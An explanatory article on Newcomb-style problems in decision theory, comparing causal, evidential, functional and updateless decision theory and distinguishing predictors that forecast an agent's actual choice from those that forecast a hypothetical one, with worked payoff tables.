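# Straight and counterfactual predictors in Newcomb-style problems

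## Newcomb's problem and the decision theories that disagree about it

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent ought to choose. A predictor forecasts which of two options an agent will take and, before the agent chooses, fills a box or leaves it empty according to the forecast. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Philosophers have since built many variants in which a predictor sets an agent's payoffs by forecasting what the agent does. In some, the predictor forecasts what the agent will do in a situation it will actually face, while in others it forecasts what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise. This difference bears on several long-running disputes about how the agent should act.

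### The two boxes

The agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and keeps whatever is inside. Earlier, the predictor, which many authors call Omega, forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows these rules and knows that the predictor has a good record, but does not know what it forecast this time.

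| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The puzzle needs a few more conditions, which most tellings leave unstated. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, lists thirteen. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. The agent cares only about the money, plays once, and has ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes. Without that time, the agent's thinking might influence the prediction, and then even someone who counts only the effects of an act could have a reason to lean towards one box. In Nozick's original version, the predictor also leaves the opaque box empty if it predicts that the agent will toss a coin to decide. Neal drops this rule as unmotivated.

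### An argument for each choice

Nozick restated the case for both sides in Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column in 1974. The column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, starts with expected utility, the average value of an option's outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If an agent takes both boxes, the predictor will almost certainly have foreseen this, and the agent will get $1,000. An agent who takes one box will almost certainly get $1,000,000. By this reasoning, the agent should take one box.

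The opposing argument rests on dominance, the principle that if one option is better than another in every possible state of the world, one should choose it. The opaque box already either contains $1,000,000 or is empty. If it contains the money, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. Two-boxing therefore yields $1,000 more in each column of the table.

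Of the first 148 readers who wrote to the magazine, 89 favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both. Most of the others thought the set-up was impossible or contradictory, and five proposed some way of cheating. Many one-boxers thought two-boxers were trying to outwit the predictor. Nozick, a two-boxer himself, disagreed, because a two-boxer fully expects to get $1,000 and still thinks taking both boxes is the better choice.

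Nozick illustrated the case for two-boxing with a man who does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also disposes carriers toward scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" for him to choose baseball because choosing scholarship would be a sign that he carries the gene. The son's choice is evidence about who his father is but does not affect it, and two-boxers think the same of their own choice and the contents of the opaque box. Nozick cautioned, however, that whatever makes Newcomb's problem harder than this case might also change the right answer.

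### How good the predictor has to be

The expected-utility argument does not need a near-infallible predictor. Let R be the probability that the forecast is correct, and suppose R is the same for people who take one box and people who take two. Then:

Expected payoff of one-boxing = R × $1,000,000

Expected payoff of two-boxing = $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000

If the predictor is right with probability R, the expected payoff conditional on taking one box exceeds that conditional on taking both when 2R × 1,000,000 is greater than 1,001,000, that is, when R is greater than 0.5005. At R = 0.9, the expected payoffs are $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both. A predictor only slightly better than a coin toss is enough because the prize that depends on the prediction is a thousand times the guaranteed one. If it were only ten times as large, the threshold would rise to 0.55.

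Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor's accuracy were only 0.6. Neal thinks he was wrong about this, and notes that many later writers settle for a predictor that is right 90% of the time. The dominance argument doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy, so it conflicts with the expected-utility argument at every accuracy above 0.5005.

### Four theories

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Let p be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. Since the agent's act cannot change what the predictor did earlier, p is the same for both acts. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth that plus $1,000. A CDT agent therefore two-boxes, whatever p is and however good the predictor is. Critics object that such agents end up poor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia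 of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal decision theorists answer that the problem is an unusual one that rewards irrationality.

According to evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. For each act, the agent updates its beliefs as if it had performed that act, then calculates how much money to expect. Taking one box is good evidence that the predictor filled it, so the agent one-boxes whenever R is above 0.5005. An EDT agent must take into account everything it knows, so R is the right number to use only if nothing the agent knows reveals the forecast. This condition becomes important when the boxes are transparent.

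Functional decision theory (FDT) evaluates the procedure that produces an act rather than the physical act itself. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) treat an agent's decision process as a mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results wherever something computes or accurately models that function. They compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to 6288 + 1048 although neither influences the other. A predictor with an accurate model of the agent is like the second calculator. When an FDT agent imagines its procedure concluding "take both", it must also imagine the predictor's model concluding the same and the box being empty. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the agent expects $990,000 from one-boxing and $11,000 from two-boxing, so it one-boxes. A gene for a disease contains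 no model of anyone's reasoning, so FDT does not recommend that Nozick's would-be academic play baseball. The theory is unfinished because a function that outputs "take one" does so by logical necessity, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason about it doing otherwise.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) grew out of Wei Dai's online post *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai's agent also chooses its algorithm's output everywhere that algorithm runs, and it does so without first discarding the possibilities that its observations have ruled out. Under the later form of UDT, the agent should follow the policy that is best according to the beliefs it held before observing anything. A policy is a rule for acting on whatever the agent might observe. In the standard problem, the agent sees a closed box and $1,000 whether or not the million is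 there, so its policy has only one observation to cover. Choosing a policy therefore amounts to choosing an act, and the one-boxing policy has the higher expected payoff.

### Policies, and when to judge them

One can write a policy as a table that gives an action for each possible observation. An agent with two possible observations and two actions has four such tables. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry on an online forum where much of this theory developed, gives a small example in which an agent does better by choosing the whole table at once. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result, and offers a choice between $10 and $20. The same person simulates what the agent would have picked had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two picks differ.

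| If heads, take | If tails, take | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | $10 |
| $10 | $20 | $0 |
| $20 | $10 | $0 |
| $20 | $20 | $20 |

An agent that compares the four rows takes $20 on either result. An agent that has seen heads and works out only its pick for heads must guess what it would have done on tails. If it expects it would have taken $10, it will take $10 now. Dai's first version of UDT could make this mistake, which the revised version, UDT 1.1, rules out. McAllister (2011) sets out the revision formally in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. Before any input arrives, the agent computes the expected utility of every mapping from inputs to outputs and keeps the best one. When an input arrives, the agent looks up the output in that mapping.

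A policy that looks best beforehand can require an act that looks bad when the time comes. Suppose Alice announces that she will hunt down Bob if he steals from her. If Bob believes her, he will probably leave her property alone, and she loses nothing by making the threat. But suppose he steals something small anyway. Retaliating would now only waste Alice's time and effort, even though a policy of retaliating may well have been her best option given what she believed before the theft. An agent following UDT judges the policy by those earlier beliefs and acts on whichever policy comes out best. An agent following CDT or EDT chooses the act that is best given everything it has learned by the time it acts.

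Newcomb's problem has a version of the same split. A CDT agent who hears of the problem early enough would sign a binding promise to one-box, since a promise made before the prediction can influence it. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to perform the act without being bound. Causal decision theorists can reject this inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box, but the one-boxing that results may still be irrational. Both sides accept that predictable one-boxers get richer, so more facts about payoffs will not settle the disagreement.

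In the standard problem, where the box is closed, an EDT agent one-boxes whether it decides beforehand or on the spot, because it learns nothing in between about the prediction. The problem therefore does not show how far EDT and UDT can diverge when the agent's observations reveal what the predictor did.

### What the predictor does to make its forecast

The standard problem does not specify how the predictor works, and the discussion so far has not required it to. The predictor might rely on statistics about similar people. If most philosophy students take both boxes, it can predict that each philosophy student will do so. Neal argues that present-day methods of this kind could push accuracy above the threshold, although a participant who knows too much about the method spoils the problem. A student who knows that the predictor asked only about her degree, and that most of her classmates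 take both boxes, can work out that the opaque box is empty before she decides.

The predictor might judge the agent's character, as a shrewd acquaintance does, or examine the agent's brain. Gardner and Nozick suggest that the predictor could be a graduate student from another planet who measures brain states to test a theory of human psychology. The predictor might also simulate the agent in detail and see what the simulation chooses. Neal believes that nearly perfect accuracy would require such a simulation. Using one also raises the question of whether the agent could be the simulation.

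An FDT agent's choice can depend on how the predictor makes its forecast. In *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), an online essay that proposes a more workable version of FDT, the agent takes one box when the predictor simulates the agent's reasoning, but takes both when the predictor only checks for a gene that correlates 99.9% with two-boxing, because the agent's reasoning can't change the gene or a forecast based on it.

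The standard problem also doesn't specify the situation in which the predictor is forecasting the agent's choice, but this omission is harmless because only one situation is possible. The agent will see a closed box next to a visible $1,000 whatever the forecast is, since the forecast affects only what is inside the closed box. If the opaque box were made of glass, the agent would see either $1,000,000 or an empty box before choosing, and might act differently in the two cases. The predictor would have to make its forecast before the box's contents were set, and that forecast would determine which case the agent faced. It would then be unclear which of the two situations the forecast was about.

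## What makes a predictor counterfactual

The 2026 essay on pragmatic FDT divides predictors into two kinds. A straight predictor knows what the agent will do and does not visibly change the situation in response, though it may change something the agent can't see. The predictor in the standard Newcomb's problem is straight because the box is closed. A counterfactual predictor knows what the agent would have done in a scenario that may not be the real one. The essay puts the predictors in the transparent Newcomb's problem, Parfit's Hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging in this class. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if the traveller would pay him afterwards. In counterfactual mugging, a coin toss determines whether the predicted scenario happens.

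The scenario a counterfactual predictor considers can turn out to be real. Suppose the predictor works out what the agent would do on seeing $1,000,000 in the box, and puts the money there only if the agent would then take one box. An agent who would take one box does see the money, so the forecast was about the situation it faces, while an agent who would take both boxes sees an empty one, and the predicted situation never arises. The predictor followed the same procedure with both agents, so it would be odd to call it straight with one and counterfactual with the other. According to a footnote in the essay, the predictor is counterfactual because there is a gap between the two scenarios, meaning that the one it considers could differ from the one the agent faces, even if in a given case they are the same.

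### Drescher's transparent boxes

The transparent version of Newcomb's problem is much older than these labels. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, trace it to Allan Gibbard and William Harper. Drescher (2006), in *Good and Real*, gave a version that specifies which scenario the forecast is about. His predictor simulates the agent on the assumption that the large box holds $1,000,000, then puts $1,000,000 in the real box if and only if the simulated agent takes one box.

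Drescher restated this rule in the online discussion under *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, in reply to a reader who thought the transparent problem was incoherent. The reader had imagined an agent who takes both boxes on seeing the million but only one on seeing an empty box. If the predictor had to fill the large box exactly when the agent will in fact take only one box, it could not be right about this agent. Under Drescher's rule, the predictor finds that the agent would take both boxes on seeing the million, so it leaves the large box empty. The agent then takes only the empty box and gets nothing, but this doesn't make the predictor wrong, because it predicted only what the agent would do on seeing the million.

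*Open Box Newcomb's Problem*, a later online post, uses a similar formulation, with a perfect predictor that forecasts what the agent would do on seeing $1 million. Discussion of the post points out that if the person looking at the million is the real agent and not a simulation, that person is certain to take one box, because a perfect predictor would have left the box empty for anyone else. Read literally, the problem therefore leaves nothing to decide. A real agent disposed to take both boxes never sees the million, but its payoff still depends on what it would do if it did.

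### The distinction in symbols

The essay draws its distinction in ordinary language, but policies allow a more exact version. Let π be the agent's policy, so that π(o) is what the agent does on observing o. The predictor picks some observation o\* and forecasts π(o\*). It sets the payoffs, and perhaps also what the agent will see, based on that forecast and possibly on chance. The agent then actually observes o and does π(o).

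- The predictor is straight if o = o\* under every policy the agent might have and every way chance might turn out.
- The predictor is counterfactual if o differs from o\* under at least one policy and one outcome of chance.

In the standard problem, o\* is a closed box beside a visible $1,000. The agent observes o\* whatever its policy is, so the predictor is straight. In Drescher's version, o\* is a box with $1,000,000 in it. The agent observes o\* if π(o\*) is to take one box, but observes an empty box if π(o\*) is to take both. A single possible policy under which o differs from o\* is enough to make the predictor counterfactual.

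The definition has to cover policies that the agent doesn't have, because an agent comparing policies needs to know what would happen under each of them. If the definition covered only the agent's actual policy, Drescher's predictor would be straight for one-boxers and counterfactual for two-boxers, and an agent still deciding couldn't tell which kind it faced.

The definition also depends on what counts as an observation, which here has to include everything the agent could take into account when choosing. If a simulated agent could tell that it was in a simulation, its observation would differ from the real agent's, and even a predictor with a closed box would have a gap. The standard problem assumes that the agent cannot tell.

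### Accuracy, simulation and the number of scenarios

The definition does not depend on the predictor's accuracy. A friend who guesses correctly 60% of the time whether someone will take only the closed box is still a straight predictor, though a poor one. Drescher's predictor is counterfactual even if it never makes a mistake. An error means that the forecast differs from π(o\*), while a gap means that o differs from o\*. Either can occur without the other.

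Confusing straight and counterfactual predictors leads to mistakes in judging their accuracy. Take an agent who would take one box on seeing the million and both on seeing an empty box. If Drescher's predictor mistakenly leaves the box empty, the agent takes both. An observer who reads the empty box as a forecast of two-boxing would record a success, although the predictor wrongly answered the only question it considered. The same observer would record a failure for the agent that troubled Drescher's reader, because that agent takes only the empty box after a correct forecast. Real choices alone therefore aren't enough to measure a counterfactual predictor's accuracy. The observer would also need to know what people do in the prediction scenario, which the predictor's own rule may prevent some of them from reaching.

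The number of scenarios that the predictor examines doesn't matter either. The essay notes that a counterfactual predictor need not consider several, and Drescher's considers one. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, an online post, compares predictors that simulate the agent in front of only one arrangement of the boxes with those that simulate both. A predictor that runs both simulations might fill the large box only for agents who take one box each time. One of the simulated scenarios is then real and the other isn't, but the agent's money depends on what the agent would do in both. For such a predictor, o\* has to stand for each observation it considers, and at least one of them always differs from o. A predictor could also simulate the agent a thousand times in front of the same closed box, to average out passing moods, and still be straight.

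A counterfactual predictor does not have to run a simulation. Someone who knows the agent well can guess what she would do if she saw a million dollars. This requires nothing more than guessing what she would do with a closed box. Statistics can support either kind of forecast. If a predictor's records come from people who saw a full box, it forecasts what the agent would do if she saw a full box, even if she will actually see an empty one.

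### When a coin opens the gap

The gap in the transparent problem arises because the predictor acts on its forecast, whereas in counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment by Vladimir Nesov, it arises by chance. In LessWrong's entry *Counterfactual Mugging*, Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails.

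The prediction scenario o\* is the one in which the coin has landed tails and Omega is asking for money. The forecast affects the agent's payoff only when the agent is not in that scenario. On heads, the agent observes something else and has no choice to make, and it receives $10,000 or nothing depending on what it would have done if the coin had landed tails. On tails, the agent is in the prediction scenario and either loses $100 or keeps it, whatever the forecast was.

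A policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, compared with zero for a policy of refusing. UDT judges the policy by the beliefs the agent held before the toss, so it recommends paying. An agent following CDT or EDT who has seen the coin land tails keeps the money, because it knows that it can't get the $10,000 and that paying would leave it $100 poorer. The case for paying is harder to accept than the case for taking one box in Drescher's problem. An agent who takes one box there gets $1,000,000, while an agent who pays Omega on tails never gets anything back, and its policy can't affect how the coin lands.

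A symmetric version removes that disadvantage. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid on the other result. An agent that pays on both results gains $9,900 every time, while one that always refuses gets nothing. The predicted scenario now always differs from the real one, because Omega predicts what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way. A CDT agent still refuses, since handing over $100 on heads has no effect on what it would have done on tails. So reluctance to lose money for the sake of an outcome that never happened cannot fully explain why a CDT agent refuses in the original version.

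Scott Garrabrant devised a card game with a similar structure. Player A draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to player B. B then states a probability p that the card is high, and A loses p² dollars. B can predict A's behaviour almost perfectly but cannot watch A after the draw. If A's policy is to show only low cards, A loses nothing with a low card. With a high card, B infers that it is high because A didn't show it, sets p to 1, and A loses a dollar. The average loss is 50 cents. If A never shows a card, B can do no better than p = ½, and A loses 25 cents each time. Showing a low card would save A 25 cents in that round, but A loses less on average with a policy of keeping it hidden.

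When A holds a high card, what B infers from A's silence depends on what A would have done with a low one. B is therefore a counterfactual predictor, and the shuffle creates the gap between the actual and counterfactual cases. According to *Counterfactual Mugging*, Garrabrant prefers this game because Omega's offer feels like a trick, whereas here the player sets up the situation to withhold information. The game also shows that the structure can arise wherever one player draws inferences from another's silence, even without a powerful being that rewards hypothetical behaviour.

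The forecast and chance can also together determine whether the agent faces the situation the prediction is about. The predictor in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* predicts whether the agent would take one box on seeing $1,000,000, and checks whether a very distant digit of π is zero. It fills the box if exactly one of these is true. The agent cannot calculate the digit and gives it a 10% chance of being zero. An agent who would take one box on seeing the million therefore thinks the box is 90% likely to be full, while an agent who would take both thinks it is 10% likely.

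Drescher designed this case to expose a flaw in timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT. An agent that sees the million knows that exactly one of the two conditions holds. If it supposes that it will take both boxes, it can infer that the digit is zero and that the million would be there anyway. By this reasoning, taking both yields $1,001,000 and taking one yields $1,000,000. But the digit doesn't depend on anyone's choice, and agents who reason this way usually find the box empty. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed the theory, agreed that this part was unfinished. The difficulty arises because the agent observes something that its decision has already helped to bring about, which cannot happen with a straight predictor.

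### Predictors that announce their forecast

The essay's two definitions leave out a predictor that tells the agent its forecast, such as "you will take both boxes", and has to be right about what the agent does after hearing it. Such a predictor isn't straight, because the announcement visibly changes the agent's situation. It isn't counterfactual in the essay's sense either, because the forecast is about the choice the agent actually makes.

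The definitions depend on whether the forecast changes what the agent sees before choosing and on whether the prediction scenario can fail to be real. All four combinations of these conditions are possible.

| Does the forecast change what the agent sees before choosing? | Can the prediction scenario fail to be the real one? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Newcomb's problem with a closed box |
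| Yes | Yes | Drescher's transparent boxes |
| No | Yes | Counterfactual mugging |
| Yes | No | A predictor that announces its forecast and must be right about the choice that follows |

An announcing predictor cannot fix o\* in advance, because each possible forecast f produces its own observation, o_f, in which the agent hears f. The predictor needs an f for which π(o_f) = f, so that the agent fulfils the forecast after hearing it. An agent who always takes both boxes will take both after hearing "both". An agent who does whatever the predictor announces fits either forecast, so the predictor has to choose between them on some other ground. For an agent who does the opposite of whatever it hears, no such f exists, and more computing power would not help the predictor find one.

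*Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* calls these last two agents the conformist and the rebel. A transparent box works as an announcement whenever its contents have to match the agent's real choice, which is how Drescher's reader had understood the problem. The post describes a predictor that looks for a match. It simulates the agent seeing one arrangement of the boxes, say with the million in place, and stops if the agent's choice fits. Otherwise it tries the other arrangement. A conformist fits whichever arrangement the predictor tries first, so the order of the simulations determines whether the conformist gets the million. A rebel fits neither, so the predictor needs a fallback. The post suggests leaving both boxes empty, which gives the agent a third arrangement it might see, one that predicts neither choice.

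In the discussion with Drescher, Yudkowsky raised a problem in which a predictor's announcement gives an agent a reason to reject whichever option it leans towards. The agent must choose red or green, and one of them is fatal. The predictor tells the agent that a simulation of it, given the same information, chose the wrong colour and died. If the agent leans towards red, it can infer that the simulation chose red and that green is safe. If it switches to green, the same reasoning implies that red is safe. Yudkowsky called the problem unsolvable, meaning that the agent loses whatever it does. Drescher replied that the two colours are equally bad given what the agent knows, so it may as well pick either.

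The discussion under *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* also includes a way for the predictor to make this statement honestly. The predictor simulates telling the agent that it chose wrongly. If the simulated agent then picks the wrong colour, the predictor makes the statement to the real agent, and otherwise it says nothing. This makes it a counterfactual predictor whose prediction scenario is the one in which the agent hears the statement. An agent who hears nothing should work out which colour it would have picked after hearing the statement and pick that one, because the predictor's silence means that this colour is safe.

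A predictor can therefore avoid the impossible requirements created by announcing a prediction if it forecasts what the agent would do in one fixed scenario. But the agent's real choice may then be one that the predictor never considered.

### How straight predictors already defeat CDT

CDT has trouble with predictors even when there is no gap. The essay on pragmatic FDT argues that it doesn't matter that Omega fills the box before the agent chooses. Suppose Omega runs its prediction algorithm and fills the box only after the agent commits to a choice. The algorithm gives the same answer no matter when Omega runs it. A CDT agent still takes both boxes, because its act does not cause the algorithm's answer, even if the answer comes later.

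Oesterheld and Conitzer showed how to use this blind spot to take money from a CDT agent. In their Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two closed boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer sees the same two closed boxes whatever she predicted, so the seller is a straight predictor.

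A box that the buyer chooses has only a 0.25 probability of holding $3, so it is worth $0.75 on average, and paying $1 for it loses him an average of $0.25. Under EDT, he therefore buys nothing. Under CDT, he uses the probabilities he held before treating his own choice as evidence. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy nothing, the first box and the second box, respectively. These add up to 1. The first box holds money unless she predicted he would buy it, so its chance of being full is p₀ + p₂. The second box's chance is p₀ + p₁. The two chances add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is ½ or more. Under CDT, he therefore expects to gain at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from buying one of the boxes, and he buys it.

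Once the buyer has paid and knows which box he took, he agrees with the seller that it has a 25% chance of holding money, and he wishes he had not bought it. He could have foreseen this regret, but if he follows CDT, he still buys.

Oesterheld and Conitzer then add an earlier choice that turns the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer cannot commit on Monday to refusing the boxes on Tuesday. He predicts his Tuesday choice as he would any other event, and expects to buy a box and lose $0.25. He therefore pays the $0.20, although he could have kept all his money by turning down both offers. This is a Dutch book, a set of deals that an agent accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss.

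The Monday calculation also corrects the essay's claim that a CDT agent cannot believe in reliable predictors of itself. On Monday the buyer fully accepts that the seller can predict what he will do on Tuesday, and he accepts it again after he has bought a box. He disregards her accuracy only while he is making the choice she predicted.

A CDT buyer would have to be completely unpredictable to keep the seller from profiting. If she can identify the box he will buy 55% of the time, any prize between $2 and about $2.22 will attract him and still earn her a profit on average. A defender of CDT might answer that a sufficiently clever buyer would be completely unpredictable, but people rarely are. By October 2020, one online rock-paper-scissors program had played about 2.2 million rounds against people and had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost. A coin that the seller can't predict would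 help the buyer, but she could watch for it and empty both boxes if he tossed one. CDT would then advise against tossing it, because the toss would cause him to lose, and he would go back to choosing predictably.

Another defence is that a theory may reasonably give different advice at different times. CDT already does so in Newcomb's problem, where the agent loses its influence over the prediction once the predictor has made it. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the buyer loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller made her prediction on Sunday. The advice changes only because the buyer's choice has moved from the future into the present.

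One could also try to repair CDT. Some philosophers require a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best once the agent is sure of making it. No choice in the Adversarial Offer is ratifiable. Being sure of buying one box makes the other look better, and being sure of buying neither makes both look worth buying. A CDT agent could instead follow whatever plan it would have committed to at the outset. That would rule out the $0.20 payment, but the agent would still lose money on average when it faces the boxes with no earlier decision. Its choices would also depend on trivial details. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans its brain on Friday, and the agent faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. The agent should take one box, because it would have committed to that on Thursday. Without the peppermint decision, its first decision would come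 after the scan, so it should take both.

The most promising repair drops the assumption that the buyer has a single probability for each prediction. He could consider several sets of probabilities, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is, and judge each option by the set that makes it look worst. He would then buy nothing, but would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as dominance requires. Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case "a devastating counterexample to orthodox, two-boxing CDT", and it is very strong evidence against the orthodox theory. It seems to be weaker evidence against two-boxing, since their own last repair modifies CDT to avoid the purchase without giving up two-boxing.

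EDT handles the Adversarial Offer and one-boxes when Newcomb's box is closed. It has trouble when the agent can see what the predictor did. Before looking into a transparent box, an EDT agent would pay to commit itself to one-boxing, because the commitment would be good evidence that the box is full. After looking, it takes both boxes, because its choice can't give it any more evidence about contents it has already seen.

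## Which scenario the predictor asks about when the boxes are transparent

An agent who can see into both boxes needs two plans, one for finding $1,000,000 in the large box and one for finding it empty. The predictor can make the money depend on either plan. Yudkowsky and Soares use the plan for a full box. In their statement of the transparent Newcomb problem, a predictor with 99% accuracy has put $1,000,000 in the large box if and only if she predicted that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. The agent sees that both boxes are full and must decide whether to leave the $1,000.

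### Earlier versions

Yudkowsky and Soares credit this version to Drescher's *Good and Real*, but philosophers had discussed transparent boxes nearly thirty years earlier. The usual source is Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1976), a discussion paper published in 1978. Their purpose differed from Drescher's. *Riches and Rationality* (Gallow 2019) credits them with an argument against evidential theorists who cite the wealth of one-boxers as support for their view. When the boxes are transparent, evidential theorists also take both and end up as poor as causal theorists.

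Gallow retells the case as a round in a game show with two transparent cups. The right cup always holds $10. The left cup holds $100 if the predictor forecast that the contestant would take only the left cup, and nothing if it forecast that she would take both. One contestant, Fred, finds the $100, takes it and leaves the $10. Erica, who follows EDT, and Chloe, who follows CDT, find their left cups empty. They agree that Fred should have taken the $10 as well.

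Gallow doesn't specify whether the predictor was predicting a choice made on seeing a full left cup or an empty one. The argument requires only that Fred made what both women regard as a mistake and still ended up richer than they did. But a contestant who would act differently in the two cases could not work out what the predictor would do with her cup.

Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an online reference entry, has Omega ask what the player would do on seeing a full box, as Yudkowsky and Soares do. Omega has been right in a couple of dozen games, in that everyone who saw a full box took only that box. Some people who saw an empty box were indignant. Arbital replies that they are probably wrong about what they would have done with a full one, given Omega's record in the cases anyone can check.

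### Four policies under four rules

The predictor could use any of several rules to decide whether to fill the large box. Four of them are enough to show how much depends on which rule it uses.

- Full-box rule: fill the box if and only if the agent would take one box on seeing it full.
- Empty-box rule: fill the box if and only if the agent would take one box on seeing it empty.
- Two-question rule: fill the box if and only if the agent would take one box in both cases.
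- Real-choice rule: fill the box if and only if the agent really does end up taking one box.

The agent has four policies, because she can take one box or both in each of the two cases. The table gives her payoff under each rule when the predictor makes no mistakes. The words in brackets show whether the scenario the predictor asked about is the real one. Under the two-question rule, the predictor asks about two scenarios, and exactly one of them is real.

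| What the agent would do | Full-box rule | Empty-box rule | Two-question rule | Real-choice rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box if full, one if empty | $1,000,000 (real) | $1,000,000 (not real) | $1,000,000 (one real) | $1,000,000 (real) |
| One box if full, both if empty (conformist) | $1,000,000 (real) | $1,000 (real) | $1,000 (one real) | $1,000,000 or $1,000 (real) |
| Both if full, one if empty (rebel) | $0 (not real) | $1,001,000 (not real) | $0 (one real) | No consistent outcome |
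| Both if full, both if empty | $1,000 (not real) | $1,000 (real) | $1,000 (one real) | $1,000 (real) |

Under every rule, an agent who always takes one box gets $1,000,000 and an agent who always takes both gets $1,000. Their choices don't depend on what they see, so it makes no difference which scenario the predictor asks about. The rule matters only for the conformist and the rebel.

The rebel does best of all under the empty-box rule. The predictor works out that she would leave the $1,000 behind if the large box were empty, so it fills the box. She then sees $1,000,000 and takes both boxes, which loses her no money because the predictor never asked what she would do in that case. If the predictor is perfect, she never finds the large box empty. If it is right 99% of the time, she finds it empty in one game out of a hundred on average and leaves with nothing. Her policy is still worth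 0.99 × $1,001,000 = $990,990 on average, compared with $990,000 for always taking one box and $11,000 for always taking both.

*Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, by Dawn Drescher (not the Drescher who wrote *Good and Real*), describes a predictor whose rule is similar to the two-question rule. The predictor simulates the agent in front of each arrangement. If the agent takes one box both times, it fills both boxes, and if she takes both boxes both times, it fills only the small one. An agent who chooses differently in the two simulations gets a default arrangement. If the default were two empty boxes, the conformist would get nothing instead of the $1,000 in the table.

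### Why the predictor can't always match the real choice

The real-choice rule seems the most natural way to extend Newcomb's original problem to transparent boxes. It is also the only one of the four rules that a predictor can be unable to follow, no matter how clever it is. The predictor can only fill the large box or leave it empty, so for any policy we can try both options and check whether the agent's choice is consistent with the rule.

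As with a predictor that announces its forecast, the rebel fits neither option, since she takes both boxes if the large one is full and only the large one if it is empty. The conformist fits both, so the rule doesn't determine whether she gets $1,000,000 or $1,000. An agent who does the same thing in both cases fits exactly one option.

The rule still fails if the predictor is allowed some errors. A predictor that tries to match the agent's real choice is always wrong about the rebel and always right about the conformist, even if it tosses a coin to decide what to put in the box. A stipulation that the predictor is 99% accurate about each agent's real choice is therefore false for both.

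The source of the trouble is easy to see in symbols. Let c be the contents of the box and π(c) the agent's choice on seeing them. Let F turn a choice into contents, so that F(one box) = full and F(both boxes) = empty. The real-choice rule demands

c = F(π(c)),

and the full-box rule demands

c = F(π(full)).

In the first equation, c appears on both sides, so the predictor has to find contents that lead to a choice for which it would set those same contents. The equation may have zero, one or two solutions. In the second equation, c appears only on the left. The predictor gets one answer to its question and sets the contents accordingly, so each policy has exactly one outcome. The empty-box and two-question rules also give each policy exactly one outcome, for the same reason.

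One participant in the discussion under *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* thought that the simulator would run forever, because it needs the agent's choice to set the box and the agent needs to see the box to choose. That objection would be fair if the simulator tried to follow the real-choice rule. Under the full-box rule, the simulator can show the simulated agent $1,000,000 without first working out what the real box will hold.

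The contents of the box then reveal something about the agent's choice in the prediction scenario, which may not be the choice she is about to make. In an example from Arbital, the agent has until the end of the day to decide, and resolves to take one box if and only if the S&P 500 rises that day. If she sees a full box, Omega has predicted that she will take one box and therefore that the index will rise, so she can buy options that pay off if it does.

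If she sees an empty box, the inference is weaker. Omega has forecast that she would have taken both boxes after seeing a full one, which means the index would have fallen in that scenario. To bet on a real fall, she has to assume that she would have made the same resolution in front of a full box and that the options she would have bought there would not have moved the market.

### Choosing in front of a full box

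Suppose the predictor follows the full-box rule with 99% accuracy and the agent sees $1,000,000. Under CDT, she compares the effects of her two acts while holding the box's contents fixed. Taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking one yields $1,000,000, so she takes both.

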